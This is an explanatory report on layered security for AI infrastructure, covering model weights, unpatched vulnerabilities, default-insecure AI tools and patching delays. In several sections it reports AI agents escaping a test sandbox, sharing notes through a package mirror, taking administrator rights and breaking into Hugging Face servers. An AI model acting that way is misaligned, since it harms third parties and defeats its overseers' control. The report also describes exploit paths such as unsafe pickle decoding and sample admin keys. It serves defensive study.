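# Layered security for AI infrastructure: unpatched vulnerabilities and the protection of model weights

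## What AI infrastructure holds and what an attacker wants

AI infrastructure is the hardware and software that a company uses to train AI models and run them for users: data centres full of specialised chips, storage systems, networks, and the many programs that connect them. Much of it is the same equipment that any large internet company runs, with the same weaknesses. It is unusual because it holds model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model. The same machines also hold users' data, as well as the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) with which people and programs prove that they may use a system.

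Engineers change this infrastructure constantly, and their changes occasionally leave a security gap: a software flaw, an unsafe setting, an exposed service or a leaked credential. Nobody has found a way to prevent every gap. Layered security aims to stop an intruder who exploits one gap from reaching the weights or private data.

### One model's path from training data to users

Training begins with data, which developers often scrape from public sources or buy from commercial aggregators, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation. No weights exist yet at this stage, but private data may, because a developer can train on its users' conversations, and business customers upload their own files for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples). The machines that clean and convert this data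 hold credentials for the storage systems around them, which makes them a useful entry point for an attacker. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models and datasets, began on a data-processing machine and reached several internal clusters after the intruder harvested credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

The weights first appear in the training cluster, a group of machines that work as one system. It may run thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic, for months. The weights sit in GPU memory and change at every training step. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so engineers split it across a group of them, and they often run several such groups in parallel on different portions of the data. The cluster can therefore hold several complete copies of the weights at once, although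 a single machine may hold only part of one.

Long training runs break down often. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang et al., 2026) cites a 54-day period of Meta's Llama 3 training in which 419 unexpected failures interrupted the job, close to eight a day. The training program therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment, along with whatever else it needs to resume.

Most of a training snapshot is data for the optimizer, the part of the training program that works out how to adjust each parameter (one learned number). Han and colleagues count 2 bytes per parameter for the weights in the form the model computes with, and another 12 for the optimizer. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore has 140 gigabytes of weights in a 980-gigabyte snapshot. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the checkpoint of such a model at about 840 gigabytes, which is the optimizer's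 12 bytes per parameter alone. *LLMTailor* (2026) arrives at the same ratio as Han and colleagues, with a checkpoint at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. A thief needs the whole snapshot to resume training exactly where it stopped, but only about a seventh of it to run the model, so the size of the stored files overstates how much data a thief who only wants to run the model has to move.

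Training also produces many checkpoints, stored in several places. In the design that Han and colleagues tested, each machine keeps its recent changes in its own memory and a neighbour's, while full snapshots go to remote storage that survives the loss of a whole rack. The remote storage is probably the most concentrated target on the training side because it holds complete checkpoints, often from many points in the run, whereas an intruder on one training machine would find only fragments.

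Copies spread from there because researchers want checkpoints to test, compare and fine-tune. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company withdrew a family of research models, then isolated their checkpoints in restricted storage and removed the copies from their original research locations. OpenAI had locked down the weights by July 23, and on July 29 it shut down one more little-used checkpoint from the same family that it had missed at first.

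When a developer releases a model, it sends the weights from one checkpoint to every data centre that will serve the model, including some owned by cloud companies. It no longer needs the optimizer's data. Some customers run a model on their own premises. In each case, an inference server holds the weights in memory and answers users' requests. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes servers that load the weights into GPU memory at start-up and keep them there unchanged for what may be millions of requests. Each group of chips that serves the model independently needs a complete copy of the weights, so a popular model has a great many copies.

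User data, including prompts, uploaded files and answers, passes through the server too, and logs and conversation databases may keep it afterwards. The server also needs a credential to fetch the weights.

Jain and colleagues consider inference the high-risk phase because training happens in a few tightly managed clusters, while inference runs on rented hardware in many places. They were proposing a defence for inference, however, and OpenAI's overlooked checkpoint is a reason to doubt that research copies are always so tightly managed. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, also treats deployed models as prime targets because they connect to outside networks. The 2024 RAND report spreads its attention more evenly, listing five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service, and customers' premises.

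### Containers and the services they share

Most of the programs along this path share a machine with others and run in containers. A container is a packaged program with its own files and settings, separated from the other containers on the same machine. All the containers on a machine still share its kernel, the core of the operating system. Scheduling software decides which machine in the cluster runs each container and restarts the ones that crash, so whoever controls the scheduler can get into every container in the cluster.

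Containers also depend on shared services. Modern programs consist largely of ready-made packages that other people publish online, and a package mirror stores these internally so that containers can fetch them without contacting the public internet. OpenAI set up its research containers this way to reduce direct outside access while still allowing installations, and let some of them read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. An experiment tracker records each training run's settings, results and often the location of its saved checkpoints. A model gateway receives requests from applications at one address, checks who sent them, counts the usage and forwards each request to the right model, often using keys that it holds for all the applications.

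These services are useful because everything can reach them, but that also exposes them to attack. An intruder who takes over one container may find nothing of value inside it, but that container can reach the mirror, as can thousands of others.

### The vocabulary of flaws and fixes

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do what the designers meant to prevent, such as running their own commands on a server. A patch is an update from the software's maker that fixes the flaw. Most publicly known vulnerabilities have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, made up of a year and a serial number, that identifies them in a public catalogue. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the maker has issued a patch, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

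The same bug can be a zero-day first and an unpatched known flaw later. Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, became public in 2014. RAND cites reports that attackers had been using it for months by then. Many systems stayed vulnerable long after a patch was available. A system's exposure window runs from when attackers can first use a flaw until someone fixes it on that system, so the length of the window for Heartbleed varied from company to company.

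An intruder uses a gap to gain a foothold, which is the first machine or account they control. Moving from there to other machines or accounts inside the same organisation is called lateral movement.

### Comparing weights, user data and credentials

The case for guarding weights above all else is mostly economic. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. It estimates that someone who has the weights can generate a thousand tokens, roughly 750 words, for under half a cent. A thief therefore avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make the same point by comparing stolen weights with stolen research ideas. An idea may leak in a short conversation, but the thief still needs chips, data and engineers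 to build anything with it, whereas a file of weights gives "immediate, deployable capability".

Safety is the other reason to protect model weights. Many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove them and share an unrestricted version. The developer can't monitor people who use a stolen copy, and no one can recall it. Newer models will reduce its commercial value, sometimes quickly, but it will keep any dangerous abilities it had when it was stolen.

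RAND puts the size of the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, in the terabytes. It counts this as an advantage for the defender, because a transfer that large is easier to notice or prevent.

User data offers no such advantage, because it can be much smaller than model weights. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion gives the sizes of two private files, 16 and 731 megabytes. They were research material rather than personal records, but they illustrate the difference in scale. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model are about 190 times as large as the bigger file. Collections of text conversations can be smaller still, and their theft harms people who had no say in how the company protected the data. That loss is also permanent, because users can't change facts such as their medical histories once they are exposed.

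A credential may be a few dozen characters long, so limits on the volume of outgoing data do not stop an attacker from taking one. It is valuable mainly for the access it gives. It is also the only one of the three assets that the owner can make useless after a theft, by cancelling it and issuing another, provided the owner knows which credentials the intruder saw.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of a leading model's weights being stolen as of December 2025. RAND, writing earlier, counted at least one and arguably two occasions on which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. The two statements are compatible if a leak by someone with legitimate access does not count as theft. The absence of public cases is fairly weak reassurance, because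 many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public.

### Defence in depth and RAND's scale of attackers

Defence in depth means assuming that any single protection may fail and putting another behind it. A company that works this way patches its servers promptly but also plans for an intruder getting into one of them. It works out what the intruder could reach from that server, which credentials are stored there, and who would notice the intrusion.

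The 2024 RAND report gives the fullest public list of what the layers are up against. From the literature and interviews with more than 30 experts, its researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing credentials
- undermining the access-control system
- going around that system altogether
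- attacks specific to AI
- gaining unusual access to data or networks, for instance by wiretap
- physical intrusion
- tampering with suppliers
- recruiting or coercing people

The attacks on RAND's list range from mundane ones, such as exploiting outdated software or a less secure second copy of the data, to armed break-ins. RAND reports that the vast majority have been used in the real world. It also warns that heavy spending on defenses against one category of attack does not make up for weak defenses against another, since an attacker who can bribe an employee does not need a software flaw.

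RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC) and defines five security levels (SL) by the class that each should withstand. The figures below, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, are for a single operation.

| Attacker class | Rough scale of one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited training, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
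| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most moderate or untargeted professional efforts |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access and far fewer resources | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: leading state-level groups, standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: likely stops most of these operations |
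| OC5: the top states' highest priorities | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of these operations |

The wording weakens from "likely" to "could plausibly" at the last step, and the evidence is also weaker for the more capable attackers. Experts scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, and RAND found that they agreed much more about the first three classes than about the two state-level ones. They largely agreed about ordinary digital intrusion. They disagreed most about side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a machine's physical emissions or timing, and about whether states hold large numbers of zero-days. The scores imply that only the two highest classes could plausibly succeed with eight of the 38 vectors, so a company that plans only for criminals and insiders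 could leave those eight out of its defences.

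## How changes to models and pipelines create security gaps

When a change to AI infrastructure breaks something, engineers find out quickly because a job crashes or a colleague complains. A change that weakens security usually causes no such trouble. A system that lets in unauthorized users will still pass ordinary tests, because those tests only check that authorized users have access.

OpenAI came to a similar view after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. The intruders were OpenAI's own AI agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves, which had escaped from an isolated environment while the company was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI's August 2026 report attributes accidental gaps to human error, to seemingly unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks, and to people who change a system without realising that it matters for security. It concludes that a company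 cannot establish a security invariant once and rely on it from then on. A security invariant is a property that must hold after every change, such as "no test machine can reach the weight store". OpenAI gives no figures for how often each cause occurs, so its list is a judgement, but documented cases from other AI systems fit it well.

### Tools that arrive without a login

Many AI tools began on a researcher's own computer, or in a cluster where only colleagues were on the network and a login would have been a nuisance. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, still works this way. By default, it accepts connections only from the same computer and requires no password. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that this becomes dangerous when someone opens Ollama's port (the numbered channel through which other machines reach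 a program) to the internet, because anyone can then use the models on the server and add new ones. The person who opened the port probably just wanted to let colleagues use the model.

Users have asked Ollama's maintainers for a built-in login, and in 2024 one contributor submitted working code. The maintainers declined it, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), and advised people to put a proxy in front, which is a second program that checks who is connecting. The advice is sound, but it relies on whoever opens the port to add the login, and they may not know it is missing. When the security company Rapid7 scanned 7,675 open Ollama servers in November 2026, it found signs of outside access on 4,209 of them, or 55%. On 1,817 servers, for instance, someone had loaded models from a bare numerical address. OpenAI's agents benefited from a similar oversight when they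 took over a research application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left online without a login, and used it as a base for the intrusion.

Other tools are insecure by default. CipherWatch's *AI Inference Frameworks Are a First-Class Attack Surface* (2026), an unsigned commentary, describes one example, KTransformers, a framework for running language models on GPU servers. Its scheduler accepted connections without a login from any machine that could reach it, and would run code sent in a message. An engineer who installed it to try a new model could expose the server without changing any settings. Researchers writing in The Hacker News (2026) scanned a million exposed services and found that many AI projects leave authentication off by default.

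The setup guide for LiteLLM, a widely used model gateway, contains a sample administrator key with a comment telling operators to replace it, but operators can end up running the gateway with the sample. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026), the security company Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the internet in February 2026, and 294 of them accepted the sample key. On 191 of those 294, nobody had set a key at all. Setting a key also turns on authentication, so older versions treated every visitor to a gateway without one as an administrator. An administrator can read the stored keys for every model provider and see the prompts passing through. LiteLLM's security policy does not count such setup mistakes as vulnerabilities, so a company that looks only for CVE numbers would probably miss this gap.

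### Shared credentials and new file formats

OpenAI's research containers needed a credential to install software from the internal package mirror, a product called Artifactory, and many containers shared the same credential by design. In May 2026, agents in separate runs used it to leave notes for one another on the mirror, without exploiting a software flaw. In late June, agents combined the shared credential with a previously unknown flaw in an old feature for renewing access tokens, and obtained administrator rights over the mirror. Whoever decided to share the credential could not have known about that flaw, but sharing it put agents in any of those containers in a position to look for one.

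New models and datasets often come in new file formats, and each format needs a loader, the code that reads the file. Some formats can do more than hold data. HDF5, which is common in science, lets a file refer to data stored outside itself. This is useful on a scientist's own computer, where the person opening the file can already read everything on the disk, but Hugging Face's dataset servers open files that strangers upload. OpenAI's agents uploaded a dataset that used this feature, and a server returned some of its own files, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. The agents then found that the loader for another kind of dataset description could execute commands, and they eventually ran code on 41 of the servers.

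Adding image support to a program that previously handled only text can create a similar gap. CipherWatch reports that attackers exploited a flaw in the vision-language module of LMDeploy, another framework for running models, within 13 hours of its disclosure.

### Copied code and incomplete fixes

Developers of inference engines, the software that runs models on an inference server, often borrow from one another. In 2024 the security company Oligo Security found a serious flaw in Meta's Llama Stack. The program accepted network messages without checking who sent them, then decoded them with pickle, Python's built-in method for turning stored bytes back into objects. Decoding a pickle can run code hidden inside it, so anyone who could send a message could take over the server. Meta fixed the flaw that October by switching to a safer format.

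Oligo then found nearly identical code in other engines and named the pattern ShadowMQ, after ZeroMQ, the messaging library involved. The vulnerable file in the SGLang engine opens with the words "Adapted from vLLM", a rival engine. Modular's Max server had borrowed code from both. Meta's patch didn't fix any of these projects because each had its own copy of the vulnerable code. vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM issued fixes in May 2025, seven months after Meta, and Modular followed in June. When Oligo published its account in November 2025, SGLang's fixes were still incomplete and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable.

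The Hacker News (2025) traced all of these vulnerabilities back to Meta's flaw, but Oligo's evidence for direct copying is strongest for SGLang and Modular. Separate teams could also have made the same mistake by following the same examples. Oligo notes that documentation rarely warns about the unsafe function and that AI coding tools tend to repeat it. KTransformers had the same combination of ZeroMQ, pickle and no login in 2026, well over a year after Meta's fix. If its developers wrote that code themselves, a defender who searches only for copies of the original file would miss it, so it makes more sense to search for the unsafe function.

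Even a patch for the right product may fix only part of a flaw. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets containers use the GPUs of the machine they run on. In September 2024, NVIDIA patched a flaw that let a malicious container reach the host machine's files. The toolkit checked something and used it a moment later, and an attacker could change it in between. Researchers who reviewed the patch that October found the problem persisted, according to Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132*. The remaining flaw received its own public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), on February 12, 2025. For more than four months, companies that had installed the September update remained vulnerable but had good reason to believe they were safe.

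Versions of the toolkit up to 1.17.3 were vulnerable in their default configuration. Version 1.17.4 is vulnerable only if an administrator turns on an optional compatibility feature, so someone who turns it on later to get a program working reopens the gap. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) records another serious flaw in the toolkit, made public in July 2025, in the code that prepares a container to start. It affected even companies that had applied all the earlier fixes.

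OpenAI had a similar experience with its package mirror, which ran on Artifactory. On July 5 and 6 it blocked the vulnerable parts that the agents had used and withdrew the shared credential from new workloads. It resumed its hacking tests on July 7. By July 9 an agent had reached the internet through a different flaw in Artifactory. The company eventually removed the software from that environment.

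### Three harmless changes that expose a checkpoint store

Most of the cases so far involve a single identifiable mistake. Gaps caused by a combination of changes are harder to spot, as the following hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a company keeps all its checkpoints in one store, and its test machines can read only one folder there. An engineer looking for a memory problem opens a debug port on a test machine. The port accepts commands without a login, but only other machines on the test network can reach it, and everyone on that network is already allowed to run commands there.

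The following week, the test scripts fail because each training run now saves to a new folder, so the storage team widens the test machines' permission from one folder to the whole store. The machines still cannot change anything, and only trusted staff use them. Ten days later, a network engineer adds a route from the contractors' network to the test network so that contractors can view a page of test results.

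All three changes work, and a careful reviewer could approve each one. Together they allow an intruder who controls one contractor's laptop to reach the debug port, run commands on the test machine and read every checkpoint the company has. Closing the port or the route would stop this attack, and restoring the old permission would limit the loss to one folder. But no program in the chain contains a flaw, so no software maker will issue a patch or a warning.

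Reviewers cannot realistically examine every combination of changes by hand, since forty changes in a month make 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three. They can far more easily state an invariant, such as "no machine that contractors can reach may read the checkpoint store", and test it after each change, because the test is the same however many changes came before.

### How common exposure is

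Outside scans give some idea of how often gaps reach the public internet. Censys, a security company that scans all public IPv4 addresses, counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, 63% more than in October 2025 (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*). An earlier preview by Censys (2026) put the number above 294,000, up from about 183,000. The total evidently depends on what is counted, but both counts show similar growth. The largest group, 113,926 servers, ran n8n, an automation tool that stores credentials for the systems it connects.

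*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a September 2026 survey by Mysterium VPN, a company that sells private internet connections, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests). Only 2% of them, or roughly 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires a credential before the server answers a web request.

The other 98% were not necessarily open, because an application can require a login on its own page even if the server does not. Direct tests suggest lower figures for particular products. The security company Intruder sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 exposed Ollama servers, and 31% answered without a login. In Wiz's test of LiteLLM, just under 10% accepted the sample key. Neither result gives a rate for AI software in general, but both tests actually attempted access, so they are better evidence of open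 access than the absence of a server login. All these companies sell security or privacy products and benefit from worrying numbers.

Raw counts can also mislead. When Wiz repeated its LiteLLM scan in August 2026, it found more than 85,000 instances, but most appeared to be test systems or honeypots, which are decoys researchers set up to attract attackers. Censys cautions that exposure alone does not prove a server is vulnerable. Outside scans also miss gaps inside a company's network, such as OpenAI's shared credential. It is also unclear from the totals how many of the servers belong to developers with valuable weights, and many are probably small installations.

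Published software flaws leave a more systematic record. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro used a keyword filter and a language model to sort 330,239 CVE records. They identified 6,086 flaws from 2018 to 2025 that affect AI systems. Of these, 2,130 were from 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024, while CVEs of all kinds grew by 17.9%. A flaw can belong to several of their categories, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

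| Part of the system | Flaws, 2018–2025 | Share of the 6,086 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs and AI hardware, including drivers | 3,127 | 51.4% | +21.6% |
| Machine-learning frameworks | 1,624 | 26.7% | +52.2% |
| Language-model tools and applications | 1,243 | 20.4% | +80.4% |
| Model serving and validation | 876 | 14.4% | +76.1% |
| Data pipelines | 755 | 12.4% | −11.4% |
| AI agents | 363 | 6.0% | +255.4% |
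| Package managers and model registries | 114 | 1.9% | +100% |
| MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools | 102 | 1.7% | from 0 to 95 |

Reported vulnerabilities grew fastest in the newest kinds of software, although some of that growth may reflect where researchers were looking. An earlier jump, in 2021, came largely from Google's audit of a single framework, TensorFlow.

Only 664 of the records, about 11%, list the underlying weakness. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser, is the most common, with 62 cases. Code injection accounts for 45, unsafe decoding of data (the ShadowMQ problem) for 38, and missing authorisation checks for 28. These are mostly old and well-understood mistakes. The ranking captures few unsafe settings, because a shared credential or a forgotten debug port does not normally receive a CVE number.

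### Whether small, frequent changes are safer

Software engineers often prefer frequent small changes to occasional large ones because small changes are easier to review and can be reversed without undoing much other work. A company that can change its systems quickly can also fix security gaps quickly.

This argument is strongest for human error within a single change and much weaker for combinations of changes. The debug port, the storage permission and the network route were all small changes, and splitting them further would not have helped any reviewer see the path they formed. Reversing a change also helps only after someone has noticed the problem, and it cannot undo the theft of a checkpoint.

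Releases can also come faster than users install them. Censys found that the median exposed n8n server was 103 releases behind the latest version, or about four months of nearly daily releases. A developer that manages its own servers should fall less far behind than these scattered users. Small changes are probably still better, provided that the company keeps testing its invariants as the changes accumulate. OpenAI recommends using AI agents to continually try to break these invariants.

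## Why known vulnerabilities stay unpatched

A patch protects a system only after someone installs it. First, a researcher has to find the flaw and report it to the software's maintainers, who confirm it, write a fix and release it. Every company that uses the software then has to notice the release, test it and install it. Each of these steps can take from hours to months.

### From discovery to installation

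The first delay comes from checking whether a reported flaw is real. AI models now find possible flaws faster than people can check them. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reports that its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by November 2, 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic describes human review as the bottleneck, and it has not yet reported some confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

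Maintainers have to repeat some of the checking of reported vulnerabilities because reports can be wrong or exaggerated. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Glasswing* that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five "confirmed" findings from a Claude model. After hours of work, one low-severity flaw remained. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high severity, while maintainers put the share at 51.3%. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design patches, according to a company update quoted on longform.social.

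Whoever finds a flaw usually keeps it secret for a fixed period so that the maintainers can prepare a fix. Anthropic has allowed 90 days, but its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. The company reasons that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so secrecy no longer lasts for months. The drawback is that if the maintainers miss the shorter deadline, everyone learns of an unfixed flaw. Anthropic will agree on a separate schedule for flaws that nobody can fix in 30 days, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard that many products follow.

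A patch often shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's security researchers think attackers may be using AI to automate this comparison because it is easier than discovering zero-days. A company that waits a month to install a patch is therefore at greater risk than it was the day before the patch came out.

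### The growing backlog

The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for 2026 by November 13, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* attributes part of it to some cataloguers adding old flaws that never had a number. But the count of serious flaws has risen too. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws from notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before that spring.

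Companies now have much more patching to do. The Next Web reports that Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, up from 309 a year earlier, and that Microsoft's fixed a record 622. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) by Krebs on Security.

Open-source projects are further behind. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 of them since early September, and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Poireault (2026) reports the two totals in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

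The figure of 217 understates the number of repairs. Anthropic counts 629, including fixes that maintainers released without the ledger entry changing to "fixed". That is still only 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported, although some of the reports were just days old. In May the company counted 75 patches for 530 serious flaws, or 14%. The two counts cover different ranges of severity, but they suggest that repairs have grown about as fast as reports, so the number of unfixed flaws has grown roughly tenfold.

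An organisation that owns both the code and the machines should be able to fix vulnerabilities faster. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a total far above the 629 open-source patches, but it does not define a "security issue", and many may have been minor settings problems.

### What slows down AI clusters

The layers of software on a GPU server must be compatible with each other. The driver, which lets the operating system control the GPU, supports only certain versions of the libraries that do the arithmetic, and those libraries support only certain versions of the training framework. Engineers therefore pin their software, specifying exact version numbers so that every machine runs the same combination. If a security fix exists only in a newer version of one layer, the other layers may have to change too, and the team must retest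 the whole combination for speed and accuracy.

Installing a new GPU driver also means stopping the programs that use the GPU, and often rebooting the machine. Machines in a training run are synchronized, so stopping one can hold up all the others. A team may therefore wait until the run ends, which could be months away. The interruption alone is a weak reason to wait, because a run like Llama 3's crashes several times a day anyway, and engineers could use some of those stops to swap in machines they have already updated. A stronger reason is the worry that a new library will change the calculations slightly and damage weeks of training before anyone notices.

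Inference servers are easier to update because engineers can take a few out of service at a time, as long as the rest can handle the traffic. Suppose a company has 100 servers and can spare five at a time, and each update takes half an hour, including reloading the weights. Updating all of them takes 20 rounds, or ten hours. If the company can spare only one, it takes 50 hours. A GPU shortage can therefore explain a delay of days at this stage, but not months. The shortage probably causes longer delays earlier, because a company with no spare GPUs has nothing on which to test the update.

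Some flaws are also in software nested several layers deep. An image-decoding library may be part of a Python package bundled in an inference engine, which is itself packaged in a container. After the library's maintainers fix a flaw, the package, the engine and the container each need a new release before the fix reaches the server. If each release takes a week, the operator waits three weeks for a patch that is already public. An operator who checks only the engine's version number may not know the library is there.

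### How soon attackers arrive

Attackers can be much quicker than that, and with LMDeploy they needed only 13 hours. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that in November 2026, attackers began exploiting five new flaws in OpenEMR, a program for managing medical records, within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. VulnCheck, where Baines works, saw this on decoy servers it had set up in seven countries.

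Attackers now regularly target AI products. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counts 28 flaws in AI products among the 495 that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of the year. Intruders used two flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, to get into VulnCheck's decoys. They installed cryptocurrency miners, tried to move to other systems on the network, and collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. Garrity does not say how soon after disclosure these attacks began.

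Estimates of how soon attackers exploit a published flaw vary widely. Garrity puts the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on VulnCheck's list at 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a much shorter time from the security company Rapid7. The companies track different attacks, and VulnCheck's list includes old flaws that attackers have only recently started to use, which lengthens the median. The shorter estimate is safer when planning for a popular program that anyone on the internet can reach.

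### How many flaws are open at once

The average number of open flaws equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time to fix them. If five new flaws a week affect software a company runs, and each takes four weeks to fix, 20 are open on average.

Attackers will never exploit most known vulnerabilities. The 495 newly exploited flaws in Garrity's count equal 1.4% of the CVEs published in the same six months. Suppose a company has an average of 20 unpatched flaws at any time, and attackers exploit 1.4% of its flaws, starting on the day each one becomes public. On average, they are exploiting 20 × 0.014 = 0.28 of the unpatched flaws. If the flaws appear independently of one another, the chance that attackers are exploiting at least one is 1 − e^−0.28, or about 24%.

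| Average time to fix | Open flaws, on average | Open flaws in use by attackers, on average | Chance that at least one is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 40 | 0.56 | 43% |
| 4 weeks | 20 | 0.28 | 24% |
| 1 week | 5 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 3 days | 2.1 | 0.03 | 3% |

The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. The 1.4% is a ratio of two counts, and some of the 495 flaws became public long before 2026, so it is not the chance that attackers will exploit a given new flaw. Attackers exploited about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026, or roughly 0.6%, within 31 days. Using that rate would lower the four-week figure to about 11%. On the other hand, attackers may favour AI serving tools over the average program. Flaws also often arrive in batches, and the calculation assumes that the company fixes dangerous flaws no sooner than harmless ones. The result is the chance that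 a usable opening exists, which is higher than the chance of a break-in because an attacker still has to find the vulnerable program and reach it.

### Why speed is not enough

Faster patching shortens each exposure window but does not reduce the number of windows. The company in the example faces five flaws a week, or 260 a year, and attackers exploit between three and four of them on average. The chance that attackers exploit at least one in a year is about 97%, whether the company patches in four weeks or one.

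Some attacks also begin before a patch is available. Garrity found that 28.93% of the exploited flaws in 2025 showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE was published. That is about 256 of the 884 flaws VulnCheck (2026) added to its list that year. The share fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. Not all of these were zero-days, since makers sometimes release a patch before the CVE appears, but a company that waited for the CVE would have been too late in every case. Installing the patch also does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

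### Choosing what to fix first

In the example, a company that knew which few flaws were dangerous could fix those within three days, leave the rest for four weeks, and face a 3% risk, compared with 7% for a company that fixed everything in a week. Many companies instead rank flaws by a severity score, which measures how much damage a flaw could do but not whether anyone is exploiting it. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) recommends ranking flaws by evidence of exploitation, how exposed the affected system is, and what its loss would cost the business.

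The number of urgent flaws has grown much more slowly than the total. The researchers in Help Net Security's article expected the number of urgent flaws to stay flat, and VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within 31 days has barely changed since 2024. Greig reports that Google's narrower count rose from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. But monthly disclosures doubled between January and August, so even by Google's count, urgent flaws are a shrinking share of those that need patching.

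Defenders have difficulty learning in time that a flaw is being exploited. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps an official list of exploited flaws, and its recent directive calls for patching within as little as three days when the danger is greatest. But the list is incomplete. By early December it included none of the OpenEMR flaws, according to Baines, and Garrity found neither of the two Langflow flaws on it. VulnCheck sells competing data, so it has an interest in pointing this out, but it observed the attacks on its own machines.

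Ranking vulnerabilities by exposure puts an internal package mirror or experiment tracker low on the list because nobody outside the company can reach it. But an intruder who already has a foothold in the network can reach these systems, so a company that always patches them last makes lateral movement easier.

### Stopgaps and rushed patches

Engineers can often block an attack before a patch is ready. The simplest way is to disable the vulnerable feature, if nobody needs it. They can also filter out requests that resemble the known attack, although an attacker may get past the filter by changing the request. Taking the service offline is the surest method but also the most disruptive. A company can probably shut down an experiment tracker for a day, but not its main product.

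Temporary workarounds, such as disabling a feature, protect against one flaw but not others in the same program, as OpenAI found with its package mirror. They also make the permanent fix seem less urgent, even though someone may later turn the feature back on.

Patches can also cause failures. In *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) cite a router upgrade that led the US aviation regulator to halt flights and a reported outage at the National Security Agency during another upgrade. They expect more such failures as AI models write changes faster than people can review them. These incidents help explain why operators insist on testing patches, though two cases do not show how often patches go wrong.

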